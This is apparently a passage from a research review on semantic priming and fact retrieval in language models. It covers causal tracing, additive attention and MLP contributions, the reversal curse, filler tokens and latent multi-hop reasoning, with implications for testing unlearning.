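Priming can depend on the direction of a link as well as on distance. People asked for the first word that comes to mind often answer "baby" to "stork" but hardly ever "stork" to "baby". The fan effect may explain this, since "baby" has many more links than "stork". In naming experiments where the target appeared at least 450 milliseconds after the start of the prime, pairs in the "stork–baby" order showed an average of 13 milliseconds of priming and pairs in the reverse order showed none. If facts worked the same way, Jack Torrance would be a better cue for *The Shining* than Stephen King, who has written dozens of other books. At shorter intervals, however, some naming experiments found priming in both directions, which a theory of one-way links doesn't readily explain.

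### Using language models to predict human priming

Much of the research concerns only the use of language models to help predict human priming. A model can do this without showing priming itself. A model can also show priming, meaning that a related word in the prompt makes a target more probable, without activation passing from item to item inside it.

Rojewska (2026), in *Predicting Human Semantic Priming Using Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared several predictors of priming on 935 pairs of English words and their Polish equivalents. Some were embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers so that the similarity of two lists can stand for the similarity of two words. The best predictor in English was fastText, a fairly simple method trained on film and television subtitles. Its correlation with the size of the priming effect was 0.29, which accounts for about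 8% of the variation between pairs. The larger of two OpenAI embedding models reached 0.22. Rojewska also asked GPT-4o mini to rate how strongly one word brings the other to mind, but these ratings had no significant correlation with priming. Every predictor did worse in Polish. A model's ratings of an association may therefore be a poor guide to the priming it produces, and the fastText result shows that predicting priming doesn't require a chatbot.

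Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) built networks of word associations from the responses of Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*. They gave each model about 12,000 cue words, 100 times each, and asked for the first three words it associated with each cue. They then linked the cues to the responses, with stronger links for more frequent responses. When they simulated spreading activation on these networks, the results correlated with human data from lexical decision tasks. But the activation spread only in the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models themselves follow such links when they retrieve a word.

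In *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*, Kinney (2025) asked two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 to list the relations among 4,988 words. He varied the settings to produce 32 networks and compared them with 423,889 responses from an earlier priming experiment. In every network, people responded more slowly when the path from prime to target was longer. The smaller version, Flash, predicted response times better than the larger version, Pro, although about a quarter of Flash's relations included a word outside the original set, compared with 6% of Pro's.

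Flash linked words much more freely than Pro. The most distant connected words were 4 or 5 links apart in Flash's networks and between 8 and 10 apart in Pro's. The number of steps at which priming fades therefore depends on how densely a researcher or model has connected the network, so a figure from one network can't be applied to another. In Pro's least successful network, the relation between path length and response time became noisy at long distances, and people responded to words with no connecting path much as they did to close neighbours.

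Kinney argues that the networks already exist in the models' weights and that the prompts only make them explicit. That is possible, but a model can also list relations between words because it was trained on dictionaries, encyclopedias and word-association surveys. Its ability to describe a network therefore doesn't show that it uses one to retrieve information.

### Priming in a model's own output

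Researchers have run priming tests on language models since at least 2020, when Misra and colleagues tested BERT, an early model from Google. Colombi and Strapparava (2025), in *Semantic Priming in GPT*, tested GPT-4o mini with 250 target words. Each prompt paired a prime with a sentence missing its target word. For example, one sentence described a Ferrari finishing six places above a Mercedes, with "above" left out, and the prime was either related to the missing word ("below") or unrelated ("postage"). If the model shows priming, the missing word should be more probable after the related prime.

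The priming effect was significant in the 127 cases where the researchers could recover the target's probability after each prime. But the model's interface showed only the 15 most likely alternatives at each step, and about 40% of the probabilities were missing. When the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates, the effect was no longer significant ($p = 0.088$). Neither analysis is satisfactory, because the values were probably not missing at random. A target is most likely to drop off the list when the model gives it a low probability. Leaving out incomplete pairs could even exclude the strongest cases of priming, in which the target was on the list after "below" but not after "postage". Using a model whose full set of probabilities is available would avoid the problem.

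Even a clear result would have applied only to direct associations, because Colombi and Strapparava chose primes with strong links to their targets. As in the fan experiments, the model also had access to the prompt, which still contained the prime.

### When a new fact leaks into other answers

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, use "priming" in a different sense. They trained models on a single new text and found that a word from it began to appear in answers to unrelated questions. For example, after training on a text that claimed people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also became more likely to call sand, polluted water and human skin vermilion.

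To study this, Sun and colleagues used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to fantasies and scrambled words. Each text ended in one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods. The researchers inserted one text at a time into the ordinary training of a model, where it took the place of one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They then gave the model the beginnings of unrelated sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and measured how much more probable the keyword had become. For a keyword $x$ and sentence beginnings $c$, the priming score is

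$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(x \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(x \mid c)}\right],$$

the average ratio of the keyword's probability after training to its probability before. A score of 100 could mean that a word went from one chance in a million to one in ten thousand, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that the model often gives the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues did confirm, however, that models with higher scores produced the keyword more often.

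The researchers measured eight properties before training, and the best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword at the end of its text. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, while more probable ones caused very little. This held for versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern. Keywords also became more probable in sentences on other themes, but much less so. When the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the relation between the keyword's initial probability and priming was much weaker, which is another sign that results from prompts may not carry over to knowledge in the weights.

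Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce the effect:

- *Stepping stones.* They rewrote a text so that it led up to the surprising word. A claim that ripe bananas are vermilion became a claim that they are not yellow but a bright red-orange, more accurately described as vermilion. For the texts that had caused the most priming, this lowered the score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama.
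- *Discarding the largest changes.* They cancelled the 8% of weight changes that were largest and kept the rest. In PaLM 2 the median score fell by 96%, and it also fell in the other two models.

In both cases the model still learned the original text. The first remedy lowered the surprise and the priming fell, which is also evidence that surprise causes the priming. The test is imperfect because the rewritten texts differed in other ways too, but the remedy worked better than rephrasing the text or adding its consequences. The mechanism remains unknown. Priming rose with memorization of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

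Training on the vermilion text changes the model's weights permanently, so it differs from priming in the psychologists' sense, where reading "lion" briefly makes an existing memory easier to reach. The experiment also doesn't show retrieval along a chain of associations, because sand has no link to joy that could lead the model to "vermilion". The model seems to have learned something too general, roughly that colours tend to be vermilion. The result does show that training on one link can alter many others, even ones that share only a theme with it. Unlearning usually works by training too, so weakening one link might also weaken or distort others. Sun and colleagues added facts but didn't try removing any, and their models were small or are now several generations old.

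### Whether activation spreads inside a model

None of these experiments on models tested mediated priming. The simplest test would measure whether a model gives "stripes" a higher probability after "lion" than after an unrelated word, with "tiger" absent from the prompt. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because a large model is trained on far more text than any person reads, and that text probably mentions lions and stripes together many times. McKoon and Ratcliff's objection is therefore stronger for models than for people, and the same problem affects tests of whether models can chain facts.

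A better design would use nonsense words, as Hayes and Bissett did. Researchers could train a model on documents that pair one invented word with a second, and on separate documents that pair the first with a third. If the second word then made the third more probable, associations from earlier training couldn't be the reason. But activation might still not have passed through the first word. Training could have given the second and third words similar representations because both appeared with the first, much as Livesay and Burgess suggest that shared contexts produce priming in people. To show that activation passes through the first word, researchers would have to find that word in the model's internal representations while the model was answering, then check whether removing it there made the third word less probable.

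## How a transformer retrieves a single fact

Mediated priming needs at least two hops. Researchers understand single-hop retrieval, such as completing "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy", much better. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that damage or block part of the model's computation and measure how the probability of the right answer changes.

### From "Colosseum" to "Italy"

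In a transformer, the representation at each token can include information from earlier tokens but not from later ones, so when the model processes "Colosseum", nothing yet indicates whether the rest of the text will be about its country, age or architect. On the standard account, early MLP blocks add many attributes of the Colosseum to the representation at that token, including Italy, Rome and its great age.

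The model has to produce the answer at the final token, "of". Attention first brings information there from the words "in the country of", which specify the relation. In later layers, attention at "of" extracts "Italy" from the enriched representation of "Colosseum".

This division of labour is possible because each layer adds to a representation instead of replacing it. If $h^{(l)}$ is the representation at a token after layer $l$, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP block, then

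$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

Later layers can therefore still read what an early layer wrote, unless something in between cancels it.

The first part of the account comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who introduced a method called causal tracing. They ran the same prompt through a model three times. The first run was normal, so a prompt about the location of the Space Needle produced "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal representation to its value from the normal run. The effect of that representation is

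$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 statements in the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just the layer 15 representation of the last token in the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Late-layer representations at the prompt's final token were also influential, and attention mattered more there.

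Causal tracing finds places where restoring the right information is enough to recover the answer, but it doesn't show how the information travels. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested how it travels by blocking the final token from reading particular earlier tokens over a span of neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, blocking access to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the final token before the subject's attributes do.

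Geva and colleagues examined the subject's representation by converting it into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the early MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

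In 68% of the prompts, at least one attention layer at the final token produced an output whose top-ranked word was the model's answer. That word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so attention did more than copy the most prominent attribute. This account does not explain a sizeable minority of cases, and it covers only facts that the models recalled correctly.

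### What later work has changed

Later studies support the outline but differ on which components hold the facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models. Early MLP blocks were the most important components in most GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

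Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models rely more on attention than on MLP blocks, but their tests conflict. In a small Qwen model, severing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced that effect by only 8%, while severing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. They suggest that information can bypass a severed attention layer, and a stronger form of blocking did show that early attention matters. It is safer to conclude that these models use both attention and MLP blocks.

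In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) question whether the MLP has to store facts. They trained small transformers on invented facts and found that each subject's initial representation had become roughly the sum of its attributes. The MLP selected the attribute that matched the relation. When the researchers froze the MLP and supplied suitable representations for a new set of facts, the model answered correctly, which would be impossible if the MLP were a lookup table for the old facts. Their preliminary experiments on large pretrained models suggest that such models may build the same kind of sum in their middle layers, which would fit Geva and colleagues' findings.

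Large models also seem to depend heavily on a small share of their neurons (the individual units of an MLP block or attention layer) for any one kind of fact. In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) disabled the 1% of neurons most important for one kind of fact, such as nationalities, and accuracy on those facts fell by over 90% in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. Disabling a random 1% lowered accuracy by less than 10%.

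### Several partial contributions add up

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and have their own learned rules for which tokens to read and what to copy. Before the output stage calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Because the final representation is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head or MLP block contributed to the logit of "Italy". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, did this for 106 prompts, mainly in a model called Pythia-2.8b. They found four kinds of contribution:

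- *Subject heads* read from "Colosseum" and raise its attributes, even irrelevant ones. One head that extracts athletes' sports produces "fight" for the Colosseum.
- *Relation heads* read from "country" and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject.
- *Mixed heads* do both. One of them adds 0.96 to the score of "Italy" from the subject's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's.
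- *MLP blocks* at the final token raise many possible answers of the right type, again largely regardless of the subject.

Across all the prompts, these four sources supplied 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of the right answer's score respectively, excluding a few components that lowered it. Most were not enough on their own to identify the answer. The model's next choices after "Italy" reflect the separate sources. "Albania", in second place, is a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and "Rome", in third, is connected to the Colosseum but isn't a country.

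A simplified example with invented numbers shows how weak contributions can produce a confident answer. Suppose the only possible words are Italy, Rome and Spain. The subject adds 2 to the scores of Italy and Rome, and the relation adds 2 to those of Italy and Spain. The output stage turns each score $z_i$ into a probability,

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

With the subject's contribution alone, Italy and Rome each have a probability of 47%. With both contributions, Italy scores 4 and the others score 2 each, which raises Italy's probability to 79%.

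Chughtai and colleagues also removed each kind of contribution in turn. On questions about which country a landmark is in, every removal at least tripled the model's loss, which rises as the probability of the right answer falls. But their prompts covered only ten relations with simple answers such as sports and countries, and the contributions may be less independent in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, relation heads often favoured the right answer because information about the subject had already moved to the relation's tokens.

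### The same sum in ACT-R

ACT-R's formula for the activation of a fact, $A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$, also adds up support from several cues. In similar notation, a transformer's score for word $i$ is roughly

$$z_i \approx b_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\, v_{h,j,i} + m_i,$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads and $j$ over the tokens of the prompt.

| ACT-R | Transformer | Closeness of the match |
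|---|---|---|
| Activation of a fact, $A_i$ | Score of a word, $z_i$ | Close, except that ACT-R scores whole facts and a transformer scores words |
| Base level, $B_i$ | Anything that favours a word whatever the prompt, $b_i$ | Loose, because the base level belongs to a fact and changes with use |
| Attention to a cue, $W_j$ | Weight a head gives to a token, $\alpha_{h,j}$ | Close for one head, whose weights add up to 1, but a model has many heads |
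| Strength of association, $S_{ji}$ | Amount a head adds to word $i$ per unit of weight on token $j$, $v_{h,j,i}$ | Fairly close, but the amount also depends on what earlier layers wrote at that token |
| None | MLP contributions at the final token, $m_i$ | No separate term in ACT-R |

The rough equivalent of practice is how often a fact appears in the training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts, including obscure ones. When it answered ordinary questions without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 85% of the stored facts from the most viewed fifth of pages but only 63% from the least viewed fifth.

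ACT-R's penalty for fan has a partial counterpart in transformers. If a cue raises $n$ words equally and nothing else competes, each word has a probability of $1/n$, whose logarithm, $-\ln n$, matches ACT-R's penalty. But the relation adds to the scores of only some of those words. A model might store hundreds of facts about the Colosseum without making "Italy" much less likely, because few of those facts name a country. This may partly explain why researchers have found only weak fan effects in models.

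### Where the comparison breaks down

A transformer runs each token through a fixed number of layers in order, so it can't return to an earlier layer or keep searching until activation reaches a threshold. This order matters when a model identifies the subject late. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same early and late sites as Meng and colleagues in every language model it tested, but only the late site in a group of models that take images as input. When the subject is shown in a picture, the model probably identifies it only after the layers that would normally add its attributes. A model can do more computation by writing intermediate text, which developers call thinking. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, this recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models designed for thinking had failed to recall directly. But each new word starts another pass through the layers and can act as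 a new cue, so thinking is more like a series of retrievals than one slow retrieval.

A sum of associations also can't represent every relation. Sydney is a city strongly associated with Australia, so adding support from "Australia" and "capital city" could favour Sydney over Canberra. To answer reliably, the model has to use the relation to select among the subject's attributes. Geva and colleagues' account includes such a step, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that information about the relation can be isolated at the final token and transplanted into another prompt. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads that read more from the subject when the relation required it. In their prompts, the relation acted mostly as another cue, which is closer to ACT-R. A model probably needs more selection when more wrong answers fit both the subject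 and the type of answer.

ACT-R's base-level activation changes with time and use, but a language model's weights stay the same after training, no matter how long a fact goes unused or how often someone asks about it. This makes models easier to test than people, because a researcher can try a thousand indirect questions, each in a new conversation, without strengthening the memory being tested.

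### Recall in only one direction

A model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to retrieve it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training text put the description first, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions. When the text put the name first, the model almost never produced the name from the description. The right name was no more probable than a random one, so there wasn't even a weak reverse association to detect. Paraphrasing the facts in the training text and adding other facts in both orders didn't help. A model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so the problem lies in what it learns from training.

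Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. It gave Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name her son when asked about her. This test is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

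One explanation for the reversal curse is that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, but doesn't directly reward it for predicting A after B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, training only on the forward direction leaves the reverse association at exactly zero. This is consistent with how recall works, since enriching the representation of "Colosseum" with "Italy" and extracting it later doesn't add "Colosseum" to the representation of "Italy".

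The reversal curse persists in newer models under ordinary training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found accuracy near 0% on reversed facts in Gemma 3, even though the training data contained many other facts in both directions. Training the model to fill in hidden words raised accuracy to 45% on facts about invented celebrities, but accuracy fell back to 0% when the hidden words never included the name the reversed question asked for. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two unrelated facts, which suggests the model had stored two separate links.

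On real facts, the gap in leading models is now much smaller. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when Calderon and colleagues asked in the original direction, and 74% in reverse. Thinking narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. When models could choose from several answers, they did at least about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the association exists in both directions but is hard to recall in reverse. The multiple-choice result doesn't necessarily show this, because a model that sees "Tom Cruise" among the options can retrieve his mother's name from his and check whether it matches, using only the forward link. Thinking might help in the same way, by producing candidates to check.

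Human associations can also be lopsided, as with "stork" and "baby", and a network can represent this by giving each direction its own strength. Models are unusual in that learning one direction can leave the other with no measurable strength. The detour from Tabitha King to her husband, Stephen King, may therefore fail even before any unlearning if the training data mostly gives his name first. A failed detour is weak evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge unless the original model could answer the same question.

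### How far the theory describes recall

ACT-R's equation describes part of single-fact recall reasonably well. Several cues each give partial support to many candidates, and the model usually outputs the candidate with the most support. "Spreading" is only an analogy, though. Early layers add Italy to the representation of the Colosseum, but none of these experiments shows that Italy then activates its own associates, as it would in Quillian's network.

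The additive part could matter for unlearning even without spread. Suppose a method weakens one contribution to the right answer just enough for a rival answer to rank higher. A question with more cues might then add enough support to make the right answer rank first again, without any chain of facts. Other parts of the model may also compensate for the weakened contribution. When researchers disable a component involved in recall, later components sometimes make up part of the loss, and Chughtai and colleagues had to allow for this when they measured each contribution's importance.

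## How often models combine stored facts without writing out the steps

To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model needs two stored facts: Stevie Wonder sang the song, and his mother's name was Lula. Wonder is the bridge entity. A model that writes out its reasoning can name him first and then recall his mother. In latent recall, the model has to give her name immediately, so if it identifies Wonder, it does so inside its layers.

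A test of latent recall usually starts with the separate facts. Researchers ask who sang "Superstition" and who Stevie Wonder's mother was, and count the two-hop question only if the model gets both right. Otherwise a wrong answer could just mean that the model didn't know one of the facts. They then ask the two-hop question, tell the model to answer immediately, and discard any response that mentions the bridge. The success rate is

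$$\frac{\text{cases with both facts and the two-hop answer right}}{\text{cases with both facts right}}.$$

A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined the facts, because it may have used a shortcut from the song directly to the mother's name, or guessed. Researchers have dealt with this by looking for the bridge inside the model, by excluding questions with likely shortcuts, and by teaching models invented facts that no earlier text could have connected.

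### Evidence for each hop

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested each hop separately in three sizes of Llama 2, using 45,595 questions of 52 types. For the first hop, identifying the singer, it compared "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the same words about "Thriller". Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" but not "Thriller", so if the model identifies the singer, its representation at the end of the song's title should favour "Stevie" more strongly in the "Superstition" version. At the best layer, this happened for 71% of the questions in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

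For the second hop, they nudged that representation further towards "Stevie" and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, the answer moved closer in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so a tenfold increase in size brought no improvement. Evidence of both hops appeared together in roughly 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The rates were much higher for some types of question. When the question identified a country by its national anthem and asked for the president, evidence of each hop appeared in more than 80% of cases in all three models.

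These figures are not success rates. The second test shows that a stronger bridge would move the answer in the right direction, but the model might still rely mainly on something else. The method could also miss hops because it examined one layer at a time and looked only for the first token of the bridge's name.

### Removing the shortcuts

Later in 2024, several of the same researchers instead measured whether models answered correctly, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). One example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could get this right without using the year, because Johansson is American and many documents mention her and her country together. The United States is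 also a good guess for any question that ends in "the country of".

The researchers therefore kept only questions whose first and last entities never appeared in the same document. Most developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers checked this in a substitute collection of about 4.8 billion documents from six public datasets. To catch guesses, they also asked for the year "the person" was born, without naming anyone, and dropped the question for any model that still got it right. They avoided names that reveal the bridge, such as the University of Washington. That left 7,232 questions, which they put to 41 models.

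The two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had success rates of only 8.4% and 7.6%. But the results depended enormously on what kind of thing the bridge was:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

About 96% of the questions had a year as the bridge, partly because the filter had removed so many of the others. The overall figures are therefore mostly about years, and a set with more countries in it would have made the same models look much better. (The country figures come from at most 166 questions, so they are less precise.)

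Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well when the bridge is a country because training text more often presents facts about countries together or in combination. Another possible reason comes from the account of single-fact recall, in which early layers add prominent attributes to the representation of a name. A university's country is probably a more prominent attribute than its founding year. Inside Mistral 7B, the bridge did appear more often when it was a country.

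Shortcuts had inflated earlier results. When Yang and colleagues built a similar set of questions without the precautions against shortcuts, the average success rate was about three times higher. They also checked an older set, Compositional Celebrities, and found that for 85% of its questions, the first and last entities appeared together somewhere in a single public collection.

The best evidence that models still sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published all its training data in order, so researchers could confirm that the first and last entities had never appeared in the same training sequence. In 110 cases, the model knew both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question correctly at some point in 13 of them, and in 12 of those it had learned the separate facts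 first. This ability can therefore develop in ordinary training, but it was rare in this model.

Tests that exclude shortcuts address only part of a developer's concern about leaks. The filter would remove the Jack Torrance question, but a model that reaches Stephen King through a shortcut has still revealed the content. The filtered results are evidence of the extent to which a model could reach content along a path that nobody has written down, which is harder to anticipate when deciding what to remove.

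### Teaching a model new facts

Researchers who use invented facts don't have to guess what was in the training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. They used 693 such pairs of linked facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to give the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 phrasings.

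On those 243 chains, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the two-hop questions. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the right city was no more probable than a city picked from another question, so there was no partial association that a better prompt might have strengthened. The same models did well when they could write out the steps.

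One possible explanation is the order in which the layers store the facts. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies Hay too late to use her as a cue. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half would be in the right order, and the models would still get about half the questions right. The researchers also forced Llama to learn the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but this didn't help. Rewarding the model during training for representing Hay internally when it processed "Russ's spouse" didn't help either.

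The model did answer correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Putting them in one document may create a shortcut, since a document that mentions Russ and then Showing trains the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can read them there and doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

The more informative success came from mixing new facts with old ones. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked who created Nadia's favourite language, which the model could answer only by using what it already knew about Scala. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly,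 roughly a third of what it would have achieved by always combining the facts it knew. No text connects Nadia to Scala's creator, so a shortcut can't explain these correct answers.

The first version of the paper, titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, claimed that models trained on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" fail to learn "A leads to C". The results with Nadia show that this claim is too broad, and they also complicate tests of unlearning. A researcher might teach a model invented facts, remove one, and ask chained questions to see whether the model still uses it. If the model could not chain those facts before the removal, it will seem safe even if the removal failed.

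### Newer models

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and later models are much better at combining stored facts without writing out the steps. A set of questions from January 2026 links real facts through numbers, which makes shortcuts unlikely. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Hardly any text would mention rubidium and that writer together, and a model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

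| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge can't explain much of this, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the separate facts right and 96.8% of the chained questions right when it could write out its reasoning. When it couldn't, it did worse than the older Opus 4. How well known the facts are can also matter. On a selection of more familiar facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, although Gemini's fell slightly.

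The Gemini 3 Pro scores could be too high if the service sometimes hid the model's reasoning. Google doesn't let users turn that reasoning off, so the researcher who ran the test started the model's answer for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The researcher puts the chance of a serious overestimate at a bit under 10%, partly because the model still failed on four-hop questions, which written reasoning would have made easy.

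Filler tokens also raised the scores for Gemini and Opus 4. These are meaningless text between the question and the answer, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that models from before 2024 couldn't use filler, but that it raised Opus 4.5's score on maths problems from 45% to 51%.

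Adding meaningless filler to the prompt, such as a count to 300, can help a model name a Nobel laureate. The model also computes at the filler tokens, and computation at later tokens can use the results. Filler doesn't add layers, so the longest possible sequence of steps stays the same, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute and store intermediate results.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that models use filler text to work out answers. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights, on questions such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Rows of dots after the question raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek and from 69% to 75% in Kimi. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model hadn't yet processed the question.

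In another task, the models had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Brauer and colleagues could read both numbers from the representations at the dots, and when the answer was right, the sum appeared just before it. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, which suggests the models had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them. The numbers at the dots also affected the answer. In a simpler task with only one fact to retrieve, the researchers copied the contents of 100 dots from one question into another. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of answers to the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

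OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from later in 2026, can follow longer chains. An informal test compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly invented questions, and neither model produced any recorded reasoning. One question asks for the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Other versions add steps at the start by describing Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace.

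| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so the table is only a rough illustration of Astra's general ability. The model may also skip steps, such as by going straight from Einstein to the Danube. Even so, a claim that language models can't follow chains of three or four facts internally would now be out of date.

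### Which facts combine

Two experiments from 2026 help explain why a model can recall two facts perfectly and still not combine them. Both used small models trained from scratch, so the researchers controlled all the training data.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Models trained only on the biographies recalled up to 97% of single facts but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when Zinedine's closest friend was born. The researchers then added statements about some of the people that gave a friend's attributes without naming the friend. Two-hop accuracy for these people rose as high as 76% on questions the researchers had held back from the final stage of training. It stayed at 1–2% for everyone else across all nine formats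 of the added text.

Chained text that always named the friend did not help on its own. The models seem to have learned associations for particular people rather than a general method of combining facts, as Karmim and colleagues conclude. Some of what looks like combining may therefore be shortcuts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% throughout, even for the people in the chained text.

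Taken literally, the result would mean that a model can't combine facts about anyone who didn't appear in a chain in its training data. But Llama could sometimes name the creator of Nadia's favourite language, even though she had never appeared in one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two findings in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model on two groups of abstract facts. The model saw every fact separately, but the chains in its training data used only facts from one group, called the practised facts here.

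| First fact | Second fact | Result on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Near-perfect |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved late in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

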